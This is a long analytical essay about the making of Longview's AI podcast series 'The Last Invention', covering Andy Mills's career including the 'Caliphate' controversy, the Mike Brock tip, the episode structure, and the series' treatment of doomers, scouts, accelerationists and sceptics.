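# How Andy Mills and Longview made the podcast "The Last Invention"

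## The people and the company behind the series

*The Last Invention* is an eight-part audio documentary about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the core idea is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Much of the series concerns the dispute over whether anyone should build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Longview, a small American media company, released the series between 2 October and 20 November 2025. The journalist Andy Mills led the reporting, and Gregory Warner, a former foreign correspondent, hosted.

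Longview's *The Last Invention* is a narrative series, a podcast with a fixed number of scripted, edited episodes that tell one story in order. Its feed (the file that listening apps read to find episodes) carries the label "serial", the setting for shows that listeners should start at the beginning. The eight episodes range from 36 to 62 minutes and run about seven hours in total.

### Mills, from Radiolab to *Caliphate*

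Mills's early credits are mostly science stories. He was a producer at Radiolab, a science and ideas show from the New York public radio station WNYC. WNYC's *Andy Mills* lists pieces going back to November 2013, including stories about the frozen corpse of Ötzi the Iceman, the case for killing every mosquito, online crime, and pills that might free people from addiction. At The New York Times, he co-created The Daily, the paper's daily news podcast, and was, according to Longview, director of new show development. He also produced Rabbit Hole there, a limited series on internet algorithms that is probably his closest earlier work to a series on AI.

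*Caliphate*, a 12-part series about the Islamic State that the Times released in 2018, failed as reporting, and the failure bears on how far to trust another series from the same producer. Rukmini Callimachi, who covered terrorism for the paper, was the lead reporter, and Mills was the second host. He was also one of three people who came up with the idea, according to two people who knew the project. Several episodes relied on one man, Shehroze Chaudhry, a resident of Canada who told Callimachi that he had killed two people for the Islamic State. In September 2020 Canadian police charged Chaudhry with perpetrating a terrorist hoax, and the paper opened a review.

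On 18 December 2020, the New York Times reported in *New York Times Says 'Caliphate' Podcast Fell Short of Standards* that its reporters had found a history of misrepresentations by Chaudhry and nothing to corroborate the atrocities. The paper concluded that the episodes built on his claims "did not meet our standards for accuracy". In its Editors' Note, it attributed this to not assigning the series an editor who knew the subject and not pressing harder to verify Chaudhry's claims before relying so heavily on one person's account.

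In March 2018, a month before *Caliphate* was released, two senior editors read draft scripts, objected that parts relied too much on Chaudhry's uncorroborated word, and told the team to pause and do more reporting. The team decided to add an episode about the discrepancies in his story, including passport stamps that did not match the dates he had given. By the time that episode came out, on 24 May, Chaudhry had taken back his confession in an interview with the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, but he stayed in the series. After his arrest, a Times spokeswoman defended the series by saying that uncertainty about him was central to every episode that featured him. It seems to me too easy for a narrative series in particular to make an episode out of a doubt that would delay a newspaper article.

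Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the Times, called the affair an "institutional failing" and blamed the newsroom's leaders, including himself. The review had found that senior editors watched the audio staff less closely than newspaper reporters. Baquet told NPR, in a report that Delaware Public Media carried, that the review had found no dishonesty and no attempt by the *Caliphate* team to deceive editors or readers. The series had won the Times its first Peabody Award for a podcast, according to PBS's *'Caliphate' podcast didn't meet standards, The New York Times says* (2020), and the paper offered to return it.

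Much less of Mills's own account is on the public record. He talked about quitting the Times in a 2024 interview, Reason's *Andy Mills*. By then he had produced *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling*, a popular and much-disputed series for the media company The Free Press, and started a documentary podcast called *Reflector*. In an announcement on Longview's *Reflector* on 17 March 2025, he described a collapse of public trust in journalism and presented both shows as attempts to rebuild it, but did not mention *Caliphate*. Longview's short biography of Mills lists *Caliphate* among his credits but does not mention the finding. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who introduced the first episode of Warner and Mills's *The Last Invention* (2025) to his own audience, left *Caliphate* off his page for the series and listed only The Daily and Rabbit Hole from Mills's years at the Times.

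This should probably count somewhat against *The Last Invention*, which also opens with one man's story, a tip from Mike Brock about a conspiracy in Silicon Valley. But the later series doesn't depend on any one person's account. Longview lists at least four named guests for every episode, they contradict one another, and listeners can look up many of their views in their books. Editing remains a concern because Longview credits no editor or fact-checker on any of the eight episodes. That is weak evidence, since a small team may do such work without a separate credit, and Mills describes himself on the newsletter directory Reletter as an editor as well as a reporter and producer. Still, senior editors outside the team had the power to stop the earlier series in 2018, and nobody in Longview's credits obviously has that job.

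### Matthew Boll and the making of Longview

Mills's partner in the company is Matthew Boll, an audio producer, engineer and songwriter. According to Longview, Boll was on the original team at Gimlet, a podcast company that Spotify later bought, and helped create the series *Crimetown* and *Conviction: American Panic*. He won a Peabody for his work on the music for the series *Uncivil*. He and Mills made *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* with the author Megan Phelps-Roper, and the two men launched *Reflector* in April 2024.

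*Reflector* started very small, with Mills recording in his bedroom in a small Illinois town and Boll working from a studio in Chicago. Early episodes covered treatments for alcoholism, a subject Mills had more or less covered at Radiolab, and the trial of the rapper Young Thug. Later ones covered immigration and foreign aid. The show usually took a current argument and traced its history, as *The Last Invention* does with AI.

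Longview's account of itself gives no founding date, so it has to be inferred from announcements. In March 2025 Mills wrote that he and his colleagues had spent "the last few months" turning *Reflector* into a full independent outlet, which places the start of the work in the winter of 2024–25 or not long before. He promised new hosts and new shows, paused supporters' payments, and put the podcast on a break, but did not yet use the name Longview. The name came on 18 September 2025, when Boll and Mills told subscribers that they were back with *The Last Invention* and, in the post's subtitle, "our new company Longview". The first two episodes followed two weeks later.

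The legal relationship between Rockwell and Longview is less clear. A directory listing from the spring of 2025 attributes the older show, *Reflector* (2024), to Rockwell, and the audio file URLs for *The Last Invention* contain the name Rockwell Creative Studio LLC in episodes as late as April 2026. Rockwell is most likely the earlier company, or the legal one, and Longview the public name. Mills and Boll published nothing at the launch that shows whether they registered a second company or renamed the first.

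Mills and Boll founded Longview. They signed both the March and the September announcements, and Longview lists only the two of them as its team. An automatically generated summary of Mills's November 2025 interview with Digital Disruption, a technology interview show, mistakenly gives the co-founder's name as Matt Stauffer. Mills and Boll also pitched the series together. The news podcast Tangle recalled that they had got in touch a few months before October 2025 to offer it the story, in an introduction reproduced on the directory ivy.fm's page *Podcasts about Reflector*.

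Longview says it is independent of any political party, movement or ideology, and that the best journalism leaves people with "better questions, rather than easy answers". It also says that understanding how and why people disagree is often more valuable than picking a side. Any outlet could say this about itself, so it is poor evidence of fairness, but it does fit the series, which gives each of its last three episodes to a different camp in the argument over superintelligence. I expect this approach to work best where informed people really do disagree, as they do about superintelligence, and less well on plain matters of fact, where a reporter who has found the answer ought to give it.

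### Credits, and how Warner came to host

Longview lists the same credits for all eight episodes. Mills, Warner, Andrew Parsons, Megan Phelps-Roper, Boll, Seth Temple Andrews and Ethan Mannello reported and produced them. Scott Devendorf, Ben Lanz, Cobey Bienert and Boll composed the music, and Jacob Boll made the artwork.

All seven share the credit "reported and produced by", which does little to show who did what. In their own descriptions on Reletter, Boll is head of studio and Mannello is an investigative producer and reporter. Harris attributed the investigation to Warner and Mills alone. Mills and Warner therefore seem to have been the main reporters, and Boll seems to have been in charge of sound. How the other four divided the work is unknown.

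Warner had the longest record in foreign news. He had reported from Russia and Afghanistan, covered the economics of American health care for the radio programme Marketplace, and then worked in Nairobi for NPR, the American public radio network. (Harris calls him NPR's East Africa bureau chief, but NPR's biography, at WEMU's *Gregory Warner*, has "correspondent".) In 2017 he left that post and launched *Rough Translation*, an NPR podcast that followed subjects familiar to Americans into other countries, with episodes on flirting coaches in Berlin and fake news in Ukraine. Warner complained to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that the word "international" can "connote broccoli", and he meant the show to make foreign news more appealing. Explaining AI to people who do not follow it takes much the same skill. By December 2023, NPR's page for *This Is Not A Goodbye* listed him as the former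 host of *Rough Translation*.

Warner's first traceable contact with Mills and Boll's company was as a guest on the 15 February 2025 episode of *Reflector*, where he explained the history of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. A month later Mills promised listeners new hosts, and by October Warner was presenting *The Last Invention*. The guest appearance may have led to the job, but it is equally possible that Warner and the company were already talking.

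Neither Warner nor Mills seems to have explained publicly how Warner joined, or why he hosts when Mills led the reporting. The closest thing is Warner's interview on Digital Disruption, *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*, in which the presenter asked why he and his co-producers had made the series. Warner said he was drawn to the subject by realising that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, while the news was mostly about deepfakes and jobs. He said the team wanted to bring the older and larger argument to the public in a way that "didn't just freak people out".

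The series declines to pick a side, but its host gave his own view elsewhere when asked. He was sure AI would do some serious harm and thought current systems were already capable enough to be dangerous, though he called himself "kind of an optimist" about human survival.

One advantage of the arrangement is that Warner can question Mills about the reporting on the listener's behalf, as in the first episode. It is unclear whether anyone planned it for that reason. Warner appears to have had this role only in the eight-part story, not in the podcast as a whole. When Longview began adding interviews to the same feed in December 2025, the credits no longer listed Warner or Parsons, and Mills himself interviewed the political strategist Steve Bannon. Warner returned in April 2026 as the reporter of an episode the team had first made for *Reflector*, about computers built from living brain cells.

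## From a tip about a conspiracy to a history of AI

A tip gave the series its opening, though probably not its idea. In Longview's first episode, Mills tells Warner that a former technology executive contacted him "last spring" (2025) over the encrypted messaging app Signal. The man, Mike Brock, thought someone was tapping his phone, so Mills met him in person on his next trip to California. At least one colleague was probably there too, since Brock mentions sitting in a living room "with you guys" on the recording.

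Brock alleged that a faction in Silicon Valley was plotting to take over the United States government. The first phase, he said, was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led under President Trump, which would fire government workers and replace them with AI. He said AI would eventually replace the whole government and make all the important decisions in the country. Brock called this a "slow-motion, soft coup", named several well-known people as participants, and claimed that it reached as high as Vice President J.D. Vance. He also believed that private investigators had followed him. He had travelled to Washington with private security, and he said he told lawmakers there, including the Democratic congresswoman Maxine Waters, about the plot.

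Much of this was already public. In March 2025, the online magazine The UnPopulist had published Brock's essay *How Silicon Valley's Corrupted Libertarianism Is Dismantling American Democracy*, which accused Musk's young staff of moving government databases to private servers and handing decisions to algorithms controlled by a small Silicon Valley elite. Mills mentions that Brock had published some of his accusations, but only to explain why Brock thought people were after him.

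Much of the essay is a history of ideas. Brock follows an argument against democracy from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe and the blogger Curtis Yarvin to the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. This is decent evidence that some rich and influential people have given up on democracy, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on a plan, or that DOGE was the plan. WatchCats' hosts say in *Mike Brock* that he had been a senior executive at Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. That job would have shown him what people in the industry believed, but not necessarily what DOGE was doing.

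### What Mills could confirm

Mills says he made some phone calls and briefly describes the results. He could not confirm some of the claims, and his one example is that Waters did not respond to his interview request. Other claims "started to somewhat fall apart". Then DOGE more or less collapsed, Musk left the administration, and for a while the tip seemed to be going nowhere.

This is candid, but Mills doesn't tell listeners which claims didn't hold up or why. Waters's silence doesn't settle whether Brock met her, and it has no bearing on the other claims. Musk's departure from DOGE is weak evidence against a plot, because a plot can fail. In September 2025, a few months after he left, Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* still described his vision of AI in government as mainly about "consolidating power".

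Independent reporting supported the milder part of the allegation, that DOGE wanted AI throughout the government. Reporters for 404 Media's *Inside Musk’s Government Takeover* obtained audio of a meeting in which an ally of Musk set out plans for this. Like Brock, Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* called it a coup, and argued that DOGE was using talk of waste to automate democratic decisions "cubicle by cubicle". Mills could have told listeners that this part was true, but that he couldn't establish that a secret faction planned to let AI run the country. That would have taken one more sentence and been fairer to Brock and to the people he accused.

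Instead, Mills turns to the AI industry's broader ambitions. He says that while calling people close to AI, he realised that one part of Brock's story was true and "didn't go quite far enough". Some people in Silicon Valley say openly that they want AI to replace nearly everyone with a job. He names Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, then describes what the companies are trying to build as a "digital super mind". Mills adds that a true AGI could learn any human job and that building one has long been the industry's stated goal.

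Mills was clearly right to choose this subject. The plot depended on Brock's word, while listeners can check the race to AGI against what the companies and their leaders say in public, and after *Caliphate* Mills had good reason to prefer a story that could be checked. His move from one to the other is less convincing. Brock alleged a secret plan against the government, and Mills found an open commercial project to automate work. That project could be entirely real even if the plot was entirely imaginary, but "didn't go quite far enough" makes it sound as if Brock was partly right.

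Similarly, Brock uses the word "accelerationists" for the people behind the coup, and within a minute or two Mills uses it for people who want to build AI faster, so listeners first meet this group as suspects. Mills tries to undo this impression by saying that they aren't working in secret and don't see what they are doing as a "shadowy conspiracy". Warner also calls the tip a conspiracy theory in his first lines, and he asks whether the faction is something like the Masons.

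The opening seems acceptable on balance. The doubts come within minutes of the allegation, and Mills leaves out most of the names Brock gave him. But he repeats the claim about Vance and doesn't mention asking Vance or Musk for a response. The allegation also came up again when Mills discussed the series on another podcast. The listed subjects of The Fifth Column's *Destroy All Robots…Before They Destroy US* included whether DOGE had been "a backdoor to replacing government with AI".

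### Why Mills wanted a series

Mills's interest in the subject is much older than the tip. In Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), an 81-minute interview that came out on 24 November, he said he had first noticed the argument around 2013, in interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He also said he had decided to report on AI "about a year ago", when colleagues worried that he would come off as a crazy person. That points to late 2024, before DOGE had started work. Elsewhere in the interview he gives April and May 2025 as the time when he was really digging in, which fits the tip better, and "about a year" may just be loose talk. Still, Brock's message probably reached a reporter who already had AI in mind, and the first episode makes the discovery look neater than it was. (Later in the same episode Mills does say that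 he had followed the people warning about AI for over a decade.)

Mills's stated reasons for the series are mostly about the audience. In their announcement to *Reflector*'s subscribers, Mills and Boll said that the series should bring newcomers up to date, and that they wanted people to share it with friends and family so they could form their own views. When Harris introduced the first episode, he also recommended passing the series on to friends and relatives who don't see "what the fuss is about". He added that it represents both sides in a way that he doesn't. Harris appears in the series and said he wanted to give its makers a boost, but his admission that it treats his own subject more fairly than he does is probably some evidence that it is balanced.

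In the interview Mills said it was "time to get to 101", meaning an introduction to where AI is, how it got there and what the main camps think should happen next. The programme's description goes further with the phrase "AI 101 moment", which presents 2025 as a turning point for the public.

His second reason was to start a public debate. He told Digital Disruption that the people building AGI seem sincere and have the money and the means to try. A large part of the economy and the stock market already depends on them, yet the public has never properly debated whether this is the right path. He wants that debate before the technology reshapes the world. This is a good reason even if the builders are wrong about AGI, because they would still be spending enormous sums on a mistake, and the public has an interest in that too.

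The two aims conflict somewhat, because whoever introduces newcomers to an argument has to tell them what it is about, and that settles part of it. Mills said he had found eight or nine ways of dividing up the debate inside the technology world and had narrowed them to three camps. He was also unsure how much newcomers needed to know. The series "was really supposed to be four episodes", and at one point he thought it would be 15.

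### Where Mills himself stands

When the interviewer asked Mills to pick a camp on the danger of AI, he said that he tries to remove himself in order to understand the debate, and that all three camps have an incredible case. He added that most of his personal circle had been doomers, the series' word for people who think superintelligence threatens human survival and the race to build it must stop. In the spring of 2025 he leaned that way too, somewhere between the doomers and the scouts, who think it is probably too late to stop and want society to prepare. By November he also found the accelerationists compelling and was keeping "a complete, open mind".

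He was more definite on some narrower questions. He thought that job disruption was coming faster than most people expect, and that fears of an investment bubble would probably prove true in some way. He rejected the idea that AI leaders talk about extinction as marketing, because former OpenAI employees had told him that staff discussed it over lunch. He wavered on how big the change would be. Some days AI looked to him like the light bulb at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, an early, clumsy version of something that would remake the world, and on other days he wasn't so sure.

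Mills grew up in a fundamentalist faith, expecting the apocalypse in his lifetime, and says that leaving it gave him an "allergy" to apocalyptic claims. Still, existential risk was the part of the story that interested him most. If his outlook tilted the series, it probably did so through that interest rather than through his opinions.

### What a story told in order gains and loses

A chronological story can show people changing their minds, which a single day's news report will usually miss. Mills's best example is Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2023 Altman testified before Congress and asked for regulation. In May 2025 he testified again, and by Mills's account nearly the whole hearing was about how to help American companies beat China. An ordinary news story could cover either hearing, but a series has room to try to explain what happened between them.

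Telling the history in order also helps answer people who dismiss the subject because it sounds like science fiction. Mills points out that AI research influenced science fiction films first. In the 1960s, American spending on the space race also paid for early AI laboratories, and Stanley Kubrick consulted leading AI scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which set the pattern for later films about dangerous machines. This history shows that the fears didn't start in Hollywood. It doesn't show that they are correct, since the scientists of the 1960s were badly wrong about how soon thinking machines would arrive.

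An interview would have been quicker to make than an edited series, but in an interview one guest has to explain everyone's views. On Digital Disruption, Mills had to make the accelerationists' case himself, and he admitted that he was making it sound more inspiring than they do. In an edited series, the accelerationists can make their own case, and a critic can answer immediately afterwards. But producers choose which minute of a long conversation listeners hear, and careful qualifications are easy to cut.

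The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein is a good example of someone who needs the longer form, because his view would be hard to fit into a clip or into one of three camps. In an interview that Longview added to the feed on 19 December, transcribed in StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), Klein told Mills that he takes the risk of extinction seriously but thinks that focusing on it is the wrong way to reduce it. He doubts that an AI will remake itself overnight. He worries more that people will hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody understands the systems in charge.

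Telling a story can also introduce factual errors. Mills told Digital Disruption that pioneers of neural networks (programs that learn from examples) quit their jobs to warn the world "moments after" winning their Nobel Prize and Turing Awards. In the first episode, he says that Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google meant a lot partly because Hinton is a Nobel laureate. But Hinton left Google in May 2023, about four years after he received the Turing Award and more than a year before he won the Nobel. The mistake is small and doesn't affect Hinton's argument, but a storyteller can easily miss it because the story is more dramatic if Hinton turns against his life's work at the height of his fame.

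A story with strong characters also tends to give each of them a single motive. Cynics think that AI leaders who once warned of extinction joined the race out of greed. Mills thinks they came to believe that someone would build AGI anyway and that it had better be them, an explanation he called "way more interesting". He may well be right, but people can sincerely believe they should win a race and also want the money.

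The other drawback is delay. About half a year passed between Brock's tip and the first episode, and by then the allegation about DOGE was out of date. The forecasts in the series also become dated. Roose says in the first episode that most of the people closest to the technology expect something like AGI in two or three years, or certainly within five. He was counting from 2025, so someone who starts the series a year later has to subtract a year from those estimates.

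Longview responded by adding more episodes. Mills told listeners in December that the eight parts were meant to get newcomers up to speed and that the show would now follow the story "as it continues to evolve". The new episodes are more current, but Mills also recommends starting with episode one, which is the oldest and most in need of updating.

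## How the eight episodes are arranged

*The Last Invention* has three parts. Episode 1 uses Brock's tip to introduce the race to AGI and the people who disagree about it. Episodes 2 to 5 tell the history, starting with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. They then cover game-playing programs, neural networks and the founding of the rival laboratories, and end mainly in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Episodes 6 to 8 cover the doomers, the scouts and the accelerationists, with one episode for each group. The guests below are those Longview lists, though listeners also hear other people in old recordings.

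| Episode | Minutes | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ready or Not | 36 | The tip, the race to AGI and the rival camps | Mike Brock, Kevin Roose, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (computer scientist), Connor Leahy (founder of an AI safety company), William MacAskill (philosopher), Liv Boeree (game theorist), Sam Harris |
| 2. The Signal | 54 | Turing's prediction, and why it came to sound like a film plot | Leahy, Harris, Max Tegmark (physicist), Nick Bostrom (philosopher), Robin Hanson (economist), Karen Hao (journalist), Justin Murphy (writer) |
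| 3. Playing the Wrong Game | 51 | Game-playing programs and the scientists who stuck with neural networks | Hinton, Bengio, Boeree, Hao, Keach Hagey (journalist), Jasmine Sun (writer) |
| 4. Speedrun | 62 | How people who feared AGI began racing to build it | Hao, Hagey, Sun, Bengio, Roose, Leahy |
| 5. Contact | 52 | The months after ChatGPT | Hagey, Roose, Bengio, Hinton |
| 6. The AI Doomers | 57 | The case for stopping | Leahy, Hagey, Nate Soares (AI safety researcher), Max More and Natasha Vita-More (futurists) |
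| 7. The Scouts | 55 | The case for preparing | Boeree, MacAskill, Tegmark, Bostrom |
| 8. The Accelerationists | 54 | The case for going faster | Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), Reid Hoffman (investor), Alex Williams (socialist writer), Olivier Oullier (neuroscientist), Guido de Croon (roboticist) |

The history takes about 3 hours 40 minutes, slightly more than half the series, and the three camps take about 2 hours 46 minutes. Anyone who plays the episodes in order hears more than four hours before any camp gets its own episode. This suits newcomers, who would have trouble judging a demand to stop building superintelligence before they knew who was building it and how. But the order also helps the doomers, because episode 5 makes part of their case just before their own episode begins. It covers how Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, became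 frightened by their life's work.

The camp episodes go back to before 2023. The doomers' episode starts with a group of futurists in the 1980s. The scouts' episode starts with a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where Tegmark brought the leaders of AI research together with people who feared it. Elon Musk attended and pledged $10 million for safety research, according to Longview. The episode describes how an attempt at cooperation turned into an arms race.

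### How an episode tells its story

Warner narrates, but much of the story is a conversation in which Mills tells Warner what he found and Warner asks what a newcomer might ask. The questions break up long explanations and let Mills define terms without sounding like a lecturer.

The drawback is that Warner isn't really a newcomer. He helped report every episode, and in the eighth he tells listeners that he and Mills attended a conference together. His questions are the ones the team expected listeners to have, so someone with a different doubt, such as whether AGI is possible at all, may never hear anyone raise it.

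Episode 6 on Longview's feed begins with an interviewer asking whether it's right that the doomers and the accelerationists "historically share a common origin". The guest calls it a crazy story that very few people have told properly, and traces ChatGPT, AGI and the worry about AI risk to the Extropians, a "weird offshoot" of 1980s futurists. Warner introduces the episode after this exchange. The opening is effective because listeners learn that the two sides were once one group before they hear what divides them. This shared history also explains why More and Vita-More, who were leading Extropians, appear in an episode about doomers.

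The guest's claim goes too far as history. Much of the present debate does come from the Extropians' mailing list, where Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all argued about the future, but the technology does not. Hinton had been working on neural networks since the 1970s, and the series itself describes Turing worrying in 1951 about machines taking control.

In Episode 3, the producers have to explain, using only sound, why one way of building AI beat another. In the older approach, symbolic AI, programmers wrote rules for a machine to reason with. A neural network instead adjusts millions or billions of numerical connections as it processes examples. The episode introduces the contrast through computer victories that listeners may remember, in checkers, chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!

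Bengio explains what was wrong with those victories. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won in a way that was "nothing like how human chess players do it". Hinton is the story's stubborn hero, a scientist who thinks you shouldn't abandon an unpopular idea "until you understand why it's wrong". He also says, in the episode on Longview's feed, that researchers who give up a certain requirement can get "much more powerful systems". He presumably means the requirement that people understand how the machine reaches its answers, since the episode notes say that the breakthrough sacrificed such understanding. Mills told Digital Disruption that this decades-old trade-off interested him more than the individual mistakes chatbots make.

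Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, also speaks in episode 3, where he calls AGI probably the most important technology anyone will ever invent. He isn't on the guest list, so the line most likely comes from an older recording. Episode 4 seems to depend on such recordings even more. Its main characters are Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, none of whom is a listed guest. Reporters such as Hao and Hagey tell much of their story, and the notes link to Musk's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, an interview with Barack Obama and a documentary about DeepMind's Go-playing program. Old recordings have an advantage over new interviews here because they preserve what people said before they were in a race and had to defend it. The series also has an original score, which two of its composers, Scott Devendorf and Ben Lanz, released as an album.

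The podcast sometimes oversimplifies the history. Mills describes a contest between the "symbolists", who built the winning chess and Jeopardy! programs, and the despised "connectionists", who turned out to be right. That is broadly true, but IBM's Jeopardy! program relied heavily on statistical learning from examples, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning from its own games in the 1950s.

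The producers take a bigger liberty in episode 2. According to Longview's summary, Turing predicted in 1951 that machines might take control, and "created a test to alert us when we were getting close". Turing did make that prediction, but he had proposed the test in a paper the year before, to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. He didn't present it as an alarm, so the title "The Signal" seems to reflect the producers' interpretation.

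The history is probably the best part of the series. In Podcast Review's *The Last Invention Concludes with Blind Optimism on AI*, Chloe Walker wrote that the first five episodes explain things "thoroughly, but never patronisingly". She also liked the long interviews with pioneers who had changed sides, and found the questions "probing, but not accusatory". She names Mills as a host alongside Warner, which suggests that he does much of the narration. Listeners seem to agree with her. By June 2026 the series averaged 4.8 out of 5 from 1,155 ratings on Apple Podcasts, though people who give up on a podcast rarely go back to rate it.

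### The three camps

Mills described the camps more fully on Digital Disruption. Doomers want to stop the AI race as companies now run it, because they think its risks include human extinction. Accelerationists think these fears are overblown and that AGI could lift society out of stagnation. Some also expect it to cure the nihilism they see in politics and on social media. Scouts share the doomers' fear but doubt anyone will stop. They also think stopping might be a mistake, since AGI could matter as much as fire or electricity. They want governments, universities and journalists to start working now on jobs, regulation and safety tests, because they think waiting five years would be too late.

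"Scouts" is Mills's name for this group. He insists that they have "their own place on the map" and aren't a compromise between the other two camps. Walker took them for the middle ground, people who want to move ahead slowly and cooperate. Her reading is understandable, because Mills defines the scouts by what they accept from each of the other camps.

The scheme mixes up how dangerous superintelligence is with whether anyone can stop it. A doomer and a scout may agree about the danger and disagree only about politics. Bostrom appears in the scouts' episode, but Mills says Bostrom used to count as a doomer and now sometimes comes close to being an accelerationist, "depending on the day of the week". The heads of the laboratories fit the scheme worst because, if Mills is right about their motives, they share the doomers' fear while doing what the accelerationists want.

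The scheme usefully cuts across party politics, so a listener can't easily guess someone's camp from how they vote. Williams told Mills that people have had to dig in mines, clean toilets and do repetitive factory work since the Industrial Revolution, and that a technology that freed them would be worth the risk. He would work out how to organise society afterwards. Mills also finds Peter Thiel's very different argument somewhat persuasive. Thiel argues that an obsession with safety, in everything from parenting to public investment, has made Western societies stagnate.

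Each camp gets nearly an hour to make its best case, and the three episodes differ in length by only about four minutes. But Mills thinks the doomers have worked hard on their arguments, while the accelerationists have made less effort because they are already winning. A decade ago the doomers relied on the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it destroys everything else. They have since found examples that are easier to follow.

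Listeners also hear much more from some camps than others before each camp gets its own episode. Leahy speaks in three episodes before he makes the doomers' case, and all four guests in the scouts' episode have appeared before, but none of the five guests in the accelerationists' episode has. The first episode, which introduces the dispute, has no accelerationist among its eight listed guests. Hanson, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts, adds some balance to the second.

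This partly answers Walker's main complaint. She thought it strange that the series ends with the accelerationists rather than the scouts, and said the choice made its claims to neutrality look shaky. Longview apparently settled the order early, since its trailer already introduces people sounding the alarm, then people who want to get ready, then people who dismiss the fears. Ending with the scouts wouldn't have been neutral either, because it would have suggested that the truth lies between two extremes.

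Her criticism of the final episode itself is harder to answer. She says that it begins with the hosts "giddily" describing inventions at a pro-AI conference and ends with a guest praising blind optimism while nobody pushes back. The conference was AI for Good, a United Nations event in Geneva, and Longview's recording starts with a microphone test in the crowd. The scene is lively, but it is weak as an argument, because a person can be delighted by a useful robot and still want superintelligence to come slowly or not at all. Since the series was edited, Longview could have followed the guest's speech with a reply, and it should have done so here.

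Podcast Review also found the last three episodes vague after the detailed history. Walker preferred *Shell Game*, a podcast in which the journalist Evan Ratliff started a company with AI agents as his only colleagues and reported what went wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mills couldn't observe the arrival of superintelligence the way Ratliff could observe his agents at work. But the camps also make some claims about the present, such as what current systems can do or whether safety rules have slowed anyone down, and more reporting on those would have made the episodes more concrete.

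Some critics of the industry fit none of the camps. Hao's book *Empire of AI* attacks AI companies for exploiting workers and natural resources. She appears in three of the history episodes, but no episode is devoted to that argument.

### The missing sceptics

All three camps assume that AGI is coming, or is at least likely enough to plan for. None of the eight episodes is devoted to people who doubt this. On Digital Disruption, Mills acknowledged these sceptics and promised to return to them "down the road". He had left them out because he didn't think they had much influence on the conversation among the people closest to the technology.

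He was probably right about their influence, but that is a poor reason. People who think AGI is far off are less likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so most of them will always be missing from the conversation inside those companies. Newcomers may well want to know whether the threat is real before they ask what to do about it. A better defence is that the series is about a race to build AGI, and the beliefs of the people in it matter even if they are wrong.

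Mills already partly disagreed with one prominent sceptic, Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast attacking the AI industry, but he wanted to hear him out. Mills accepted that there was a lot of hype. But he said he couldn't find any evidence that current models "can't really do anything", since businesses were already building them into their basic operations. He compared the chatbot to a website and said AI companies were investing in something more like the internet.

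He got the chance in "The AI Skeptics", which Longview released on 20 February 2026. At about 76 minutes, it is longer than any of the original eight episodes, and it has three groups of its own:

- "AI Is Grift", the view that the industry is running a con. Zitron speaks for it.
- "Wrong Path", the view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't lead to AGI without new ideas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, speaks for it.
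- "AI as Normal Technology", the view that AI is powerful but that institutions will take it up slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, speaks for it.

These people disagree with one another about as much as the original camps do. Someone who accepts Marcus's view can still fear the AGI that researchers might build with a better method. Narayanan argues that even transformative technologies take 50 or 60 years to spread fully through society, which would still be an enormous change. Only Zitron dismisses the whole enterprise. A single "sceptic" camp would have hidden these differences, so it made sense to give them a long episode with its own divisions.

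*AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, a post from the small podcast Things I Know Nothing About, harshly criticized Zitron's appearance. By its account, he spoke for about 25 minutes and suggested that Hinton's warnings were marketing for AI companies. The interviewer brought up private emails from 2017 in which Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, discussed their fears about AGI. Zitron dismissed the emails as rich men talking nonsense. He also said, "We are at the limits of what these things can do", but models released since then have shown that to be wrong. The post is one-sided about Zitron, but it praises Marcus and Narayanan for making specific arguments that listeners can weigh.

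The interviewer was right to challenge Zitron, some of whose claims were sweeping enough to warrant it. But Walker heard no such challenge at the end of the accelerationists' episode. Each of the original camps had an hour to make its best case, as Mills intended, while the most prominent sceptic had to answer contrary evidence as he made his. Both approaches are reasonable, but using them for different sides makes it harder to compare the arguments.

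The sceptics also come late in the feed, in episode 11, after the original eight episodes and two interviews. Their episode would be more useful between episodes 5 and 6. By then listeners know how ChatGPT came about, and they could consider whether the same method leads to AGI before hearing three arguments about what to do if it does.

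## Release, distribution and funding

Longview published a two-minute trailer on 15 September 2025 and the first two episodes on Thursday 2 October. Episodes 3, 4 and 5 followed on 9, 16 and 23 October. Longview released nothing on 30 October, then finished with episodes 6, 7 and 8 on 6, 13 and 20 November. Every episode came out at about 6 a.m. US Eastern time.

Releasing two episodes at once lets people who like the first go straight on to the second without waiting a week. This was especially useful here because the history doesn't start until episode 2. Episode 1 is the shortest of the eight and opens with Brock's tip, so someone who heard only that episode might have expected seven more about a plot.

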